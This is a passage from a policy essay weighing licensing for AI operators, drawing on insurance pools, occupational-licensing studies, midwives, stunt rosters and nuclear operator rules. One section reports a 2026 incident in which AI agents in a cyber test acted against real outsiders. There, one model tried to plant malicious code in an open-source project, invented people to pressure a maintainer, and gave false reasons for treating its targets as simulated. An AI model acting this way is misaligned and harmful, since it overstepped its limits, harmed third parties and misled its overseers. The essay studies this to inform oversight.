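Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues that AI developers would have a reason to monitor one another and share safety technology if each had to help pay for the others' catastrophes. They might set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for the same clients. Weil also proposes that frontier developers share liability for harms too large for one company to pay.

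An insurance pool would suit developers much better than operators. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all under one regulator, and only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so those companies could feasibly inspect each other. Operators work in every industry, and a hospital administrator in Ohio could hardly check how a bank employee in Texas supervises an AI agent.

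Investors could provide some extra money through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest in normal years but lose value if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover before licensing them. The protection is expensive because investors must put up all the money in advance. Full cover for the invented catastrophe would tie up $10 billion for an event expected once in 100,000 years.

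The government would have to cover anything larger. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Weil, and no private pool could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. Public cover can create moral hazard too. The AIUC report cites evidence that this happened under the federal terrorism insurance scheme set up after the September 11 attacks, which the report calls a straight subsidy. It favors the nuclear model, in which the industry pays a large share first.

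CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI but wait for better loss data before setting its size. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing roughly $1.4 billion in coverage, because the policies excluded acts of war and they disagreed about whether the attack was one.

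## The case against licensing operators

An insurer can charge a careful operator less than a careless one, but a licence costs them both the same. Licensing would also burden people who were never going to hurt anyone. More than a billion people use AI, mostly for tasks like letters, homework and spreadsheets. If a licence covered the general-purpose systems they use, the AI Driver's Licence course, at five to twelve hours each, would take them at least five billion hours in total, or about 2.5 million years of full-time work.

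If one user in 100,000 means to do serious harm, a billion users would include about 10,000 such people. Everyone else would have to sit an exam because of them, though the malicious users could pass it too. Opponents would rather enforce existing laws against fraud and hacking, and let victims of carelessness sue. Sharma doubts that lawsuits are enough, because plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies.

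### Wages, jobs and prices

Economists often study occupational licensing by comparing American states, because a job may need a licence in one state but not in another. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used national survey data to compare similar workers across such states. They estimated that when an occupation in a state goes from having no licensed workers to having only licensed ones, average wages rise by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, while employment falls by 29%.

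Even the workers who get licensed lose out, because their higher wages cover only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Customers value licensed workers more, but this offsets only 80% of the price increase. Overall, licensing destroys about 12% of the occupation's total value to workers and customers. Existing workers often still support it, because a law that exempts them from the training puts the cost on newcomers.

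The 29% figure would not apply directly to AI, because operating an agent is usually only part of someone's job. A hospital administrator who failed the exam would probably stay in the job and stop using the agent, or pass the work to the one colleague with a licence, who could presumably ask for a raise. A large bank could afford to put 200 employees through the course, while a two-person start-up might lose a week's work.

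Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, did not find that stricter licensing led to better work, which might have justified higher prices. They studied more than a million requests on an American website where customers compare quotes for home services, such as plumbing and painting, and later rate the person they hire. They scored how strict each state's rules were for each trade, based on fees, exams, age limits and experience requirements.

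Where licensing rules were one standard deviation stricter, customers received 2.2% fewer quotes and paid 3.2% more. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between the rules for pest controllers in Oregon, who pay $206 and pass two exams, and those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who also need five years' experience. Customers in the stricter places did not give higher ratings and were no more likely to use the website again.

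Customers also took little notice of licences. The website needed a few days to check each licence before displaying a badge, so Farronato and colleagues could compare the same person's success in getting hired just before and after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference, whereas a first customer review did. Most of the earlier research they cite, including studies of electricians, dentists and accountants, also found that stricter rules had no effect on quality or made it worse. Teaching was a partial exception, mainly in richer areas.

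These studies are weakest on the harms that matter most with AI. A customer's rating of an electrician, for example, won't reflect a wiring fault that starts a fire four years later. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed rare, costly mistakes and harm to people other than the customer. Kleiner and Soltas leave harm to third parties out of their model, but note that danger to passers-by might justify licensing construction workers.

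Kleiner and Soltas's main results also apply only to jobs that some states license and others do not. For jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine, they extrapolate that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough for a net benefit. The economic case against licensing operators is therefore strong if operating an AI agent is like painting a house, but much weaker if the agent could shut down a hospital's computers, because the patients never chose the operator and can't protect themselves by reading reviews.

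### The midwives

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that a licence can save lives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states and at least a dozen cities and towns began requiring midwives to be licensed. Because the laws took effect in different years, Anderson and colleagues could compare maternal deaths in places with and without one. The laws reduced maternal mortality by 7% to 8%. At the rate early in the period, about 700 deaths per 100,000 live births, that would mean around 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

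The setting was unusually good for measuring the effect of a licence because women typically gave birth at home with a single attendant, and nobody had regulated midwives there before. Better general hygiene might have explained the fall in deaths, so Anderson and colleagues checked whether the laws were also associated with fewer deaths from tetanus, or from sepsis unrelated to childbirth. The results suggested that general hygiene was not the reason.

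AI operators also start from almost no regulation, so a basic first requirement might get rid of the worst habits. Operators could learn not to give an agent the administrator password, much as midwives could learn to wash their hands. But by 1900 doctors knew that clean hands prevented infection, and no rules for supervising agents have that much evidence behind them. One reader of Schneier's post on licensing AI engineers argued that licensing works well once a field moves slowly and agrees on its best practices. In a faster field, examiners would be testing skills that people no longer use.

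Opponents of licensing also find some of their best evidence in the history of midwifery. Doctors led the campaign against midwives and blamed them for childbed fever, although studies at the time found more deaths among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Midwives attended roughly half of births around 1900 and 9% in 1940. The licensing laws were not the only cause of this decline, because demand was already moving towards doctors. The laws saved mothers' lives, but they also benefited doctors, who were competing with midwives.

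Licensing can widen access to an occupation as well as restrict it. Kiser used American birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began licensing midwives who were not nurses, and found that home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Hall and Horwitz argue in *Midwifery Licensing* that other laws, which prevent midwives from practising independently, raise costs and reduce access to care. The effect of a licence on access depends on what people could do before it was introduced. Anyone can now sign up for most AI systems, so a general licence would reduce access. But if only a few favoured companies may use a system, an exam open to everyone could widen access to it.

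### Who hands out the first 500 days

SAG-AFTRA's roster requires 500 days of work, and a day counts only if somebody hired the performer for it. Austin (2018), in *A Letter from the Secretary-Treasurer*, acknowledged that hiring often happens "through relationships" and "is not always based on experience or expertise". She was a stunt performer who had learned rigging by shadowing a rigger for a year without pay, which many people could not afford to do. In Goldsmiths' *I want to flip the car, I want to jump the motorcycle*, the stuntwoman La Faye Baker also says that nobody can qualify without first getting onto a set.

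The effect on careers can be large. A performer who gets 100 days of work a year reaches 500 days in five years, while an equally good performer who gets only 40 needs twelve and a half. According to The Mary Sue, which cites Rolling Stone, most performers find steady work through a few private stunt groups. LaborPress (2018) reported that none of the four main stunt organisations had any female members, though two were considering admitting women.

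Two long-standing practices have made it even harder for some performers to get those days. In "wigging", a man wears a wig and women's clothes to double for an actress. In "painting down", a white performer wears dark make-up to double for an actor of colour. Dozens of stunt performers signed an open letter in 2020 asking the union to end both, according to Deadline's *Stunt Performers Call On SAG-AFTRA To End “Paint-Downs” And “Wigging”* (2020). They blamed "nepotism, racism, intimidation and slander" for the jobs they had lost.

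In 2016, a coordinator decided that a car chase was too dangerous for the stuntwoman Deven MacNair, then drove it himself in a wig. MacNair filed a federal discrimination complaint. Her union, SAG-AFTRA, told her it had sent the production company a notice of violation, but her lawyer told Good Morning America that the contract was too weak because it required coordinators only to "endeavor" to hire women. *Paintdowns & Wiggings*, the union's guide for members, warns that safety concerns often disguise discrimination. Opponents of licensing similarly fear that exams and experience requirements can keep rivals out while appearing to protect the public.

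The union's national board voted to set up a task force on both practices, though five stunt performers on the board were opposed, according to a Deadline report on IMDb. SAG-AFTRA's *Stunt Doubling Equity* (2024) announced contract terms that now require producers to consult the union to find qualified performers who better resemble the actor.

In Britain, part of the obstacle is the cost of training, which The Guardian's *Why Stuntwomen Are Angry About ‘Wigging’* puts at about £30,000. The article counts 62 women among the register's 394 members. Researchers at Bournemouth University found that coordinators tend to rehire people they have worked with before, who are usually men. Few women therefore get the regular work that leads to becoming a coordinator.

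None of this shows that certificates caused the exclusion. Wigging went on for decades before the American roster existed, and the roster doesn't stop coordinators from hiring their friends. The problem for licensing is that a credential based on experience reproduces any bias in who was given that experience. If an AI licence required 500 days of supervised work with a high-capability system, the companies that already had such systems would in effect choose the next generation of licence holders.

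A public list can also help people whom the usual networks overlook. The stunt driver Dee Bryant told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that making women drivers more visible would leave the industry no excuse for putting a man in a wig. Some of the research that Farronato and colleagues cite suggests that licences help minority and immigrant workers show customers that they are good at their jobs.

### Permission to use a computer

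One reader of the AI Driver's Licence proposal objected to requiring permission at all. On this view, a licence is a threat because armed officers will eventually come for anyone who keeps ignoring it, and will lock up or kill those who resist. The reader compared the proposal to past controls on cryptography, which had covered only exports. The reader also predicted that committees and pressure groups would fill the exam with arbitrary rules, that businesses would use it against their competitors, and that an international standards body would give China and Russia a vote on what software people in other countries could use.

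The point about force applies to every law, including the one against driving without a licence, so it can't show which licences are unjustified, but it is a good reason to demand strong evidence before creating a new licence. The objection is also stronger for AI than for cars, because people use AI to read, write and argue about politics. Governments have licensed printing presses, which few people now think was a good idea.

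Licensing would also reduce privacy. A supplier can't check a licence without knowing who the customer is, so a worker could no longer ask an AI system anonymously about reporting an employer. The newsletter article *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* describes a step in this direction. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to verify the identity and nationality of anyone using its Fable 5 model, because of concerns about cybersecurity and misuse. Until then, a credit card had been enough to sign up for an AI assistant, and free users hadn't needed one.

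American policy in 2026 moved towards controlling access without creating a licence. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. According to okhodjaev's *The Access List*, the order specifies that nothing in the section on this review authorises a compulsory licence for releasing new models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) doubts that the review is voluntary, since the government could impose export controls on a developer that refused.

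RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, warns that a small group is deciding who may use frontier models, on terms outsiders can't see. Opponents of licensing can cite this as a sign of how officials would use a licensing power, but supporters can cite it too, because an exam with published rules and a right of appeal would be fairer than a private arrangement between officials and a developer.

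Montana has instead passed a Right to Compute Act, and a state licence for AI operators would probably face a challenge there. However, *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* (Zhukova, 2025) criticises the law for its vague rules and lack of penalties.

### Narrower licences

Supporters can meet many of these objections by narrowing the proposal. Most importantly, they could require a licence only for the use of dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws or designing work with lethal viruses. If 200,000 people needed the licence, a twelve-hour course would take 2.4 million hours in total instead of billions. Nobody would need a licence for everyday uses such as writing a letter, and most people could stay anonymous.

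Narrowing the licence in this way gives up much of the case for licensing. The company that let an unsupervised agent loose on its live website was using an ordinary commercial tool for an ordinary job, and a narrow licence would not have covered it. The boundary would also be hard to maintain, because the same general-purpose model may both fix a program and break into one. Officials would be tempted to widen the licence after each new incident.

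Identity checks could be narrower still. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that companies supplying the computing power for advanced AI verify their customers' identities, as banks do. This would leave ordinary users alone, but it would not test anyone's competence.

An open examination would solve the problem of getting the first 500 days of experience. Anyone could take it without a sponsor, an employer or a friend on the set, and a low fee would keep the cost well below the £30,000 of British stunt training. But producers also rely on the experience requirement to know that a stunt coordinator has done the job before. An exam open to complete beginners would have to measure that skill in some other way.

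Allowing several organisations to issue licences would stop one guild from keeping its competitors out. But it would not address the objection to needing permission at all, and the issuers might compete by making their exams easier.

Voluntary certification answers the most objections. Austin stressed that the American stunt roster does not "prevent any hiring", and another of Schneier's readers preferred private certification to licensing for much the same reason. People without a certificate could still work, so the effects on jobs and prices should be small, and nobody would face arrest for using software. Beginners could build a reputation before getting certified.

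People may ignore a voluntary certificate, as the homeowners ignored the licence badge. A company choosing an AI operator might take more care than someone hiring a painter, but it has little reason to pay extra for a certified one if other people would suffer most of the harm. Insurers or large customers could insist on a certificate, but that would make it compulsory in practice, and a rejected applicant might have no public board to appeal to.

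Even if the licence were narrow and the exam open, opponents would still have one good objection, that nobody has shown that passing an exam makes an AI operator safer. A government could test this by introducing the licence in one industry at a time and comparing the number of incidents, much as Anderson and colleagues compared deaths between states. It would have to decide in advance what result would make it abolish the licence, because by the time the results came in, licence holders would have an interest in keeping it.

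## What a certificate can verify about an operator

An exam makes operators safer only if it measures something that affects how they work. For the operator who left an agent unsupervised on a live website, a passport would prove identity, and an employer's records might show 500 days of running agents. A written test could establish that the operator knew not to hand over the administrator password. In a practical test, an examiner could see whether the operator noticed an agent about to delete customer records. But someone could meet all of these requirements and still skip precautions when in a hurry, which would show up only in a record of conduct over several years.

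The stunt schemes cover all five kinds of evidence, though no scheme is strong on every one.

| What the certificate covers | Where stunt schemes check it | Possible check on an AI operator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every roster and register, by naming the person | Passport or similar document |
| Hours of experience | US roster (500 days), Toronto registry (425 days) | Employers' records, system logs |
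| Knowledge | US online safety courses | Written exam |
| Skill under test | Australia's witnessed fall, Britain's six disciplines | Exercise with an agent that goes wrong on purpose |
| Conduct over time | New Zealand's safety record for new coordinators | Incident reports, disciplinary findings |

Logged hours would be weaker evidence of experience for AI operators than for stunt performers. A stunt performer has to spend a day on set to log a day, but an operator who leaves ten agents running overnight could log 80 hours by morning. A licensing body would have to count something like the decisions an operator had reviewed, and employers would need to record them.

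The practical tests in the stunt schemes mostly test performing. New Zealand comes closest to examining supervision, because candidates for the top grade submit risk assessments and must have assisted a coordinator for 200 days. Even there, the panel reads about the candidate's supervision but does not watch it. None of the schemes tests whether a candidate running a stunt will call it off when an examiner introduces a fault, though that would be the most useful kind of test for an AI operator.

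### Whether grading makes stunts safer

The organisations that run the schemes believe they improve safety. SAG-AFTRA's *Stunt & Safety* says the purpose of the US roster is to increase safety for performers and crew, although the union does not vouch for anyone's competence. The Stunt Guild of New Zealand's *SGNZ Health and Safety Guidelines* (2018) warn that hiring ungraded people could increase the risk of accidents. That is plausible, but the guild issues the grades itself and gives no accident figures to support the claim.

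Quirke's *Stunt Related Injuries in the Motion Picture and Film Industry* (2012) collects older figures on film accidents for Actsafe, a safety association in British Columbia. Fox Business' *Deaths and injuries to film and TV workers, by the numbers* reproduces an Associated Press count, and the Los Angeles Times' *Film set accidents* lists individual accidents. The largest recent survey of injuries is *Head Trauma and Concussions in Film and Television Stunt Performers* (Senn, McMichael and colleagues, 2023).

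| Source | Place and period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke | US productions, 1980–89 | List kept by a safety charity | 40 deaths, 21 of them during stunts |
| Quirke | US, 1982–84 | Studios' accident reports | 600 injuries and illnesses among union members; 53% of those hurt were stunt performers |
| Quirke | British Columbia, 2002–06 | Accepted claims for lost work or death | 43 claims by stunt performers, 25 of them for falls |
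| Fox Business | US, 1990–2014 | Investigation files, court records and news reports | At least 194 serious accidents and 43 deaths |
| Los Angeles Times | US, 1990–2014 | List of individual accidents | 205 accidents, 251 catastrophic injuries, 44 deaths |
| Senn and colleagues | Canada, 2021 | Anonymous online survey | 173 of 216 performers had hit or violently jerked their head in a stunt |

None of these figures compares graded with ungraded performers, so they can't show whether grading prevents injuries. Most also omit the number of days people spent doing stunts, which is needed to calculate an accident rate. The Associated Press found that 78% of the accidents federal workplace inspectors investigated were on union productions. That would make union productions safer than average if they did 90% of all filming, but more dangerous if they did 60%. The counts are also incomplete. According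 to CBS News, the agency found several major accidents missing from investigation records or from the inspectors' database of the most serious ones.

A fair comparison would be difficult even with better records. Coordinators presumably give the hardest stunts to the most experienced performers, so those with high grades could be injured more often even if the grades reflected real skill. The numbers are also small, with British Columbia's 43 claims averaging fewer than nine a year. If a new grading scheme prevented a quarter of them, the annual number would fall to between six and seven, but a drop of that size could easily happen by chance. The American roster doesn't provide a clean test either, because its first list was due in March 2020, the month the pandemic shut down most filming.

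The information for a proper study probably exists, though. SAG-AFTRA checks how many days its applicants have worked, and payroll companies hold the compensation claims. Matching the work records to the claims, and recording what kind of stunt each person did, would give injury rates for people on and off the roster. AI operators have no comparable records of days worked, but a licensing body could require them from the start.

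The deaths in Quirke's review suggest that the competence of the person in charge of a stunt matters most. Of the 21 people who died during stunts in the 1980s, only eight were stunt performers. The others were six actors, four camera operators, two bystanders and a pilot. A performer's certificate would have done little to protect most of them, since they depended on whoever planned the stunt and decided where people stood. That supports examining the person in charge, whether a stunt coordinator or an AI operator.

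### Why a record of conduct is hard to keep

Senn and colleagues invited 1,438 members of Canada's performers' union and received 216 complete responses. People with injuries may have been more likely to reply, while those whose injuries had ended their careers were less likely to receive the invitation, so the 80% figure could be too high or too low. The answers about reporting are more revealing. Among performers who had suffered a head impact, 65% had kept working with symptoms of concussion, and 38% said they had kept quiet about an injury for fear of losing work. The British Columbian claims for 2002 to 2006 include only two concussions.

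Some performers feared losing their place on a list. *Stunt performers' reluctance to self-report head trauma* (Russell, Beverly and colleagues, 2024) analysed written comments from 87 people in the same survey. One wrote that the biggest issue was "fear of being removed from stunt rosters". These may be coordinators' own hiring lists rather than the union's register, but the effect would be much the same, because people who could lose work over a recorded injury will try to keep it off the record.

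Operators would have the same reason to hide mistakes. Suppose an agent emails 40 customers the wrong invoice, and the operator notices within a minute and apologises. A licensing body would want to know, because the same agent might do it elsewhere. But if every report counted against the operator's licence, the operator would probably correct the invoices without reporting the mistake. After a few years, the operators with the cleanest records might be the ones who were best at hiding mistakes.

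In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident. An AI licensing body could offer similar protection for honest reports and punish only concealment and recklessness.

SAG-AFTRA is lenient with stunt coordinators in a different way. Its board has adopted standards under which coordinators should report a production's breaches of union agreements, take any action needed to keep people safe, and try to have every performer at the relevant safety meetings. If someone alleges that a coordinator has broken these standards, union staff make a preliminary inquiry. If the allegation is well founded, the union educates the coordinator about the standards and helps decide what to do next, "in lieu of any recourse" to disciplinary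 proceedings under its constitution.

That is a sensible response to a coordinator who forgot to invite someone to a safety meeting, but a weak one to a coordinator who knowingly sent a performer up on a faulty harness. The union's staff record every reported violation and the result of any inquiry, which is more than most AI companies could find out about an operator they were about to hire. But the policy does not provide for showing those records to producers or marking the coordinator's entry on the roster, so a producer who checks the roster would see the same entry for a coordinator with five violations as for one with none.

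The union is also in an awkward position because it usually represents both the coordinator and the performers at risk. A public licensing board would not represent the operators it disciplined. In New Zealand, the state imposes the most serious penalties. According to the guild's guidelines, people who run their own business, as most stunt workers there do, can face up to five years in prison or a fine of 600,000 New Zealand dollars for breaching their safety duties.

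### How much an entrance exam can filter out

If conduct is hard to record, a licensing body will rely heavily on its entrance exam. Suppose 1,000 people apply for an operator's licence, 50 of them are careless, and the exam passes 90% of the careful applicants and half of the careless ones. About 2.8% of licence holders would then be careless, compared with 5% of applicants.

| Group | Careful | Careless | Careless share |
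|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Pass at the first attempt | 855 | 25 | 2.8% |
| Pass within six attempts | 950 | 49 | 4.9% |

With a single attempt, the careless share falls from 5% to about 2.8%. The exam keeps out 25 careless people but also turns away 95 careful ones. Letting everyone try again would help those 95, but it removes nearly all of the benefit. The last row assumes six independent attempts, the number RealistSec's proposed quiz allows before it sends candidates for training. Real candidates' results would be less independent, since some careless people would fail every time and others would learn from failing.

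The exam reduces incidents by less than it reduces the share of careless operators. Suppose a careless operator has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident each year, and a careful one a 1% chance. Without the exam, 1,000 operators cause 14.5 incidents a year on average. With one attempt allowed, the 880 who pass cause about 11, or 12.6 per 1,000 operators. The exam cuts the rate by about 13%, and careful operators cause more than three-quarters of the remaining incidents.

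A better exam would help, especially if careless people could not pass it by memorising answers. But most of the remaining incidents in the example come from ordinary mistakes by people who deserved to pass. Training or tighter limits on the agents might prevent some of those, while a stricter pass mark would mainly keep more people out.

### The licence for reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each nuclear reactor operator for a named plant, and the licence ends when the operator leaves that employer. Candidates must score at least 80% on a written exam and then pass an operating test. Much of that test takes place on a simulator of their own plant's control room, where the commission's examiners watch how they handle faults.

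The licence lasts six years, but testing continues throughout. Operators retrain in cycles of up to two years, with a comprehensive written exam each cycle and an operating test every year. They also need a medical examination every two years. Anyone who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts in a quarter, or five twelve-hour ones, loses active status and must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking the controls again. The plant runs most of the retests and the commission inspects them, so even this scheme relies partly on the employer's honesty.

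These rules are stricter than those in force in 1979, when the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. The operators on duty held federal licences, but their examiners had tested them only on accidents that someone had anticipated. They had learned never to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, fill with water. When a valve stuck open, the tank appeared to be filling while the reactor was losing coolant, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission on the accident found that the simulator they had trained on could not reproduce those conditions.

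An AI version would license an operator for a particular system, such as one company's customer-service agent with access to its order records. The operator would have to pass a further test to use the same agent on the payroll. This would have helped with the website agent, because the operator's licence would not have covered running it with the administrator password.

Simulators would be easier to provide for AI operators than for nuclear operators. A company could copy its software, fill the copy with false customer data and let the operator supervise the real model there. The examiner could have the agent try to delete a table or email a stranger, and record how long the operator took to notice. The test would need to last long enough for the operator to get bored, because almost anyone can watch carefully for ten minutes with an examiner in the room.

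### When the model changes every few months

A reactor changes slowly enough for this sort of testing. Plants usually refuel every 18 to 24 months, and a simulator that candidates use to gain their required experience at the controls has to model the reactor core with its latest load of fuel. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. The new model may be better at most tasks but fail in ways the operator has never seen.

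One option is to retest operators after every major update. Suppose an operator uses three models, each with a major update every three months, and a retest takes half a day. That comes to six days a year. A bank with 200 operators would spend 1,200 working days a year on retests, or about five full-time employees. The bank could spare the time. A two-person start-up would lose 12 days a year and would probably stick with an old model, which might be less safe.

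Another option is to retest operators only when an update changes something that matters, and to give them a short briefing for other updates. Film sets already do something similar. Under the US industry's stunt bulletin, the first assistant director should call everyone involved to another safety meeting if a substantive change becomes necessary just before filming. Operators can likewise be briefed on a specific change, for example that the new model now runs commands without asking first.

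Somebody would have to decide which changes were important, and the developer knows most about them but also wants customers to upgrade. An important change could be left out, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course on the differences, but the course left out the flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes, in which 346 people died. An IVO could write the briefings for AI models, since it would already be testing each new one.

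The licence could instead test habits that apply to any model, such as granting as few permissions as possible, keeping backups and knowing how to stop an agent. These change slowly, so the licence might reasonably last for years. However, it would provide little evidence of whether the operator could recognise a failure in a model released last month.

### Whether trained people supervise AI better

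The best available studies are about people checking an AI system's answers, which is simpler than supervising an agent for hours. They give reasons to doubt that a short course is enough.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged about 73%, while the doctors who received only correct suggestions averaged about 85%.

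The trained doctors still relied too much on the AI, even though they had more training than the AI Driver's Licence would require. But the study had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger drop.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably mislead them. About 84% of those who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short training session on writing good prompts. The training may have made the consultants more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

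Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, found a similar pattern in how people judged their own work. Participants used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test. They did better than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their scores. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. This was a correlation, so it does not show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. Still, an examiner who tested only knowledge of AI might end up selecting overconfident operators.

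Skill can also fade while someone uses AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. Other changes in the clinics could explain the decline, but if AI caused it, a licence earned in 2026 would be a poor guide to how well an operator could check an agent's work unaided in 2028. Annual retests would detect such a decline if candidates had to do part of them without AI.

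Senn and colleagues warn that teaching people about head injuries does not reliably make them report one, even when it improves their knowledge. In a small earlier survey that Quirke summarises, more than a third of stunt performers had not stopped work after a concussion, and only 12% had stopped on a coordinator's advice. The person in charge of a stunt or a powerful AI system has to be willing to interrupt work that everyone else wants to finish. A practical exam could test this by putting candidates under pressure to continue, perhaps with a deadline and an examiner playing an impatient manager.

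### Expert operators and the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, specialists in testing dangerous AI systems at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, lost control of what an AI system was doing. They had set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test.

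In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

The staff would presumably have passed any operator's exam that existed at the time. Yet AISI's explanation includes several decisions an operator would make. The staff gave the agents open internet access, a risk they had judged acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. They did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible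 to solve by permitted means. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents.

This incident is the reason a good licensing course would now teach every one of these points. The experts relied on what was true of earlier models, and an exam written in June 2026 would probably have given them credit for doing so.

Better instructions might not have been enough either. In some runs, an agent went beyond its task even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) treated the models' failure to stay within their limits as a separate contributing cause, alongside weaknesses in security and monitoring.

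The choice of model seems to have mattered more than anything that varied between operators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined. All the models worked for the same organisation under broadly the same conditions. The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent, as some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Still, an operator's certificate that did not specify the model would have left out a large difference in risk.

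Reading the model's reasoning more closely would have helped less than one might expect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. An operator skimming thousands of lines could easily have accepted those justifications. When the researchers asked it directly, the model often acknowledged that an attack would harm real people, in situations where it frequently attacked anyway. They found similar results in other companies' models and warned that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

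These conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove, to find out what the models could do. But anyone who needed a licence for dangerous capabilities might well work in similar conditions, since security researchers often want those safeguards off.

AISI is now restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checking that each task can be solved as intended. None of these measures relies on a person noticing the right line of output in time. An examiner could quite easily test whether candidates take such precautions by giving them an agent and a task and inspecting the limits they set before starting the run.

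## Who pays when certified work goes wrong

Some accidents will happen even when examiners choose operators well, and the victims then need someone who can pay. Three stunt accidents between 2015 and 2019 killed one performer and left two with permanent injuries. Compensation depended mainly on employment status, the production's insurance and the country of the accident, and certificates made little difference.

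### John Bernecker and *The Walking Dead*

On July 12, 2017, John Bernecker was filming a stunt for an episode of *The Walking Dead* in Georgia. He was supposed to fall about 21 feet from a balcony, going over the rail head first, rotating and landing on his back on pads laid over a ten-foot square of cardboard boxes. The boxes left a strip of bare concrete next to the wall under the balcony. The stunt coordinator, Monty Simons, stood at the far end as the only spotter. On the first take, Bernecker's head hit that strip of concrete, and he died in hospital.

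The family's accident expert thought that an actor had accidentally touched Bernecker's back with a prop gun, causing Bernecker to grab the rail and swing inwards. According to Safety News Alert, Simons told the jury that Bernecker had asked for the pad to be further out because he was afraid of overshooting it. The family's stunt expert answered that a coordinator has to plan for a performer missing the target, and that Simons should have filled the gap with more boxes.

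The jury awarded $8.6 million, reduced to $8.084 million because it found Bernecker 6% at fault. Three judges of the Georgia Court of Appeals overturned the entire award in *Stalwart Films, LLC, et al. v. Bernecker et al* (2021). The jury had decided that Bernecker was an independent contractor, but the judges held that he was an employee because the production company, Stalwart Films, controlled the time, manner and method of his work. Workers' compensation law therefore barred the family from suing Stalwart, as well as Simons and two managers, who were Bernecker's fellow employees. Georgia's Supreme Court declined to revive the verdict that October, according to *Ga. High Court Won't Take $8M 'Walking Dead' Stuntman Case* (Manins, 2021). The federal safety regulator fined Stalwart $12,675.

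When an employee dies, workers' compensation generally goes to people who relied on their income, so the parents of a 33-year-old may get little beyond funeral costs. *Georgia Employers Bear Burden of Proving Exclusivity Rule Protects them* (Parker, 2026) reports that the Georgia appeals court has since held that an employer must prove that the exclusivity rule applies. That requirement would probably not have saved the Berneckers' verdict, because the judges in their case thought the evidence of Stalwart's control was undisputed.

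Bernecker belonged to the screen performers' union, but its coordinator roster did not exist yet, so Simons can't have been on it. At trial, the unit production manager and the first assistant director, who both had safety duties under the production's written programme, testified that they had relied on Simons's expertise. The assistant director knew the industry's guidance on spotters and padding but did not question whether the fall needed more of either. This evidence suggests that relying on an expert can be dangerous, and a formal licence might make colleagues even less willing to question the person who holds it.

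### Olivia Jackson and *Resident Evil*

On September 5, 2015, Olivia Jackson was doubling for the actress Milla Jovovich on a disused road near Pretoria. She had to ride a motorcycle at a steady 70 km/h towards a car with a camera on a mechanical arm. The plan, which had worked in rehearsal, was for the driver to order the arm up as she approached so that she could pass underneath.

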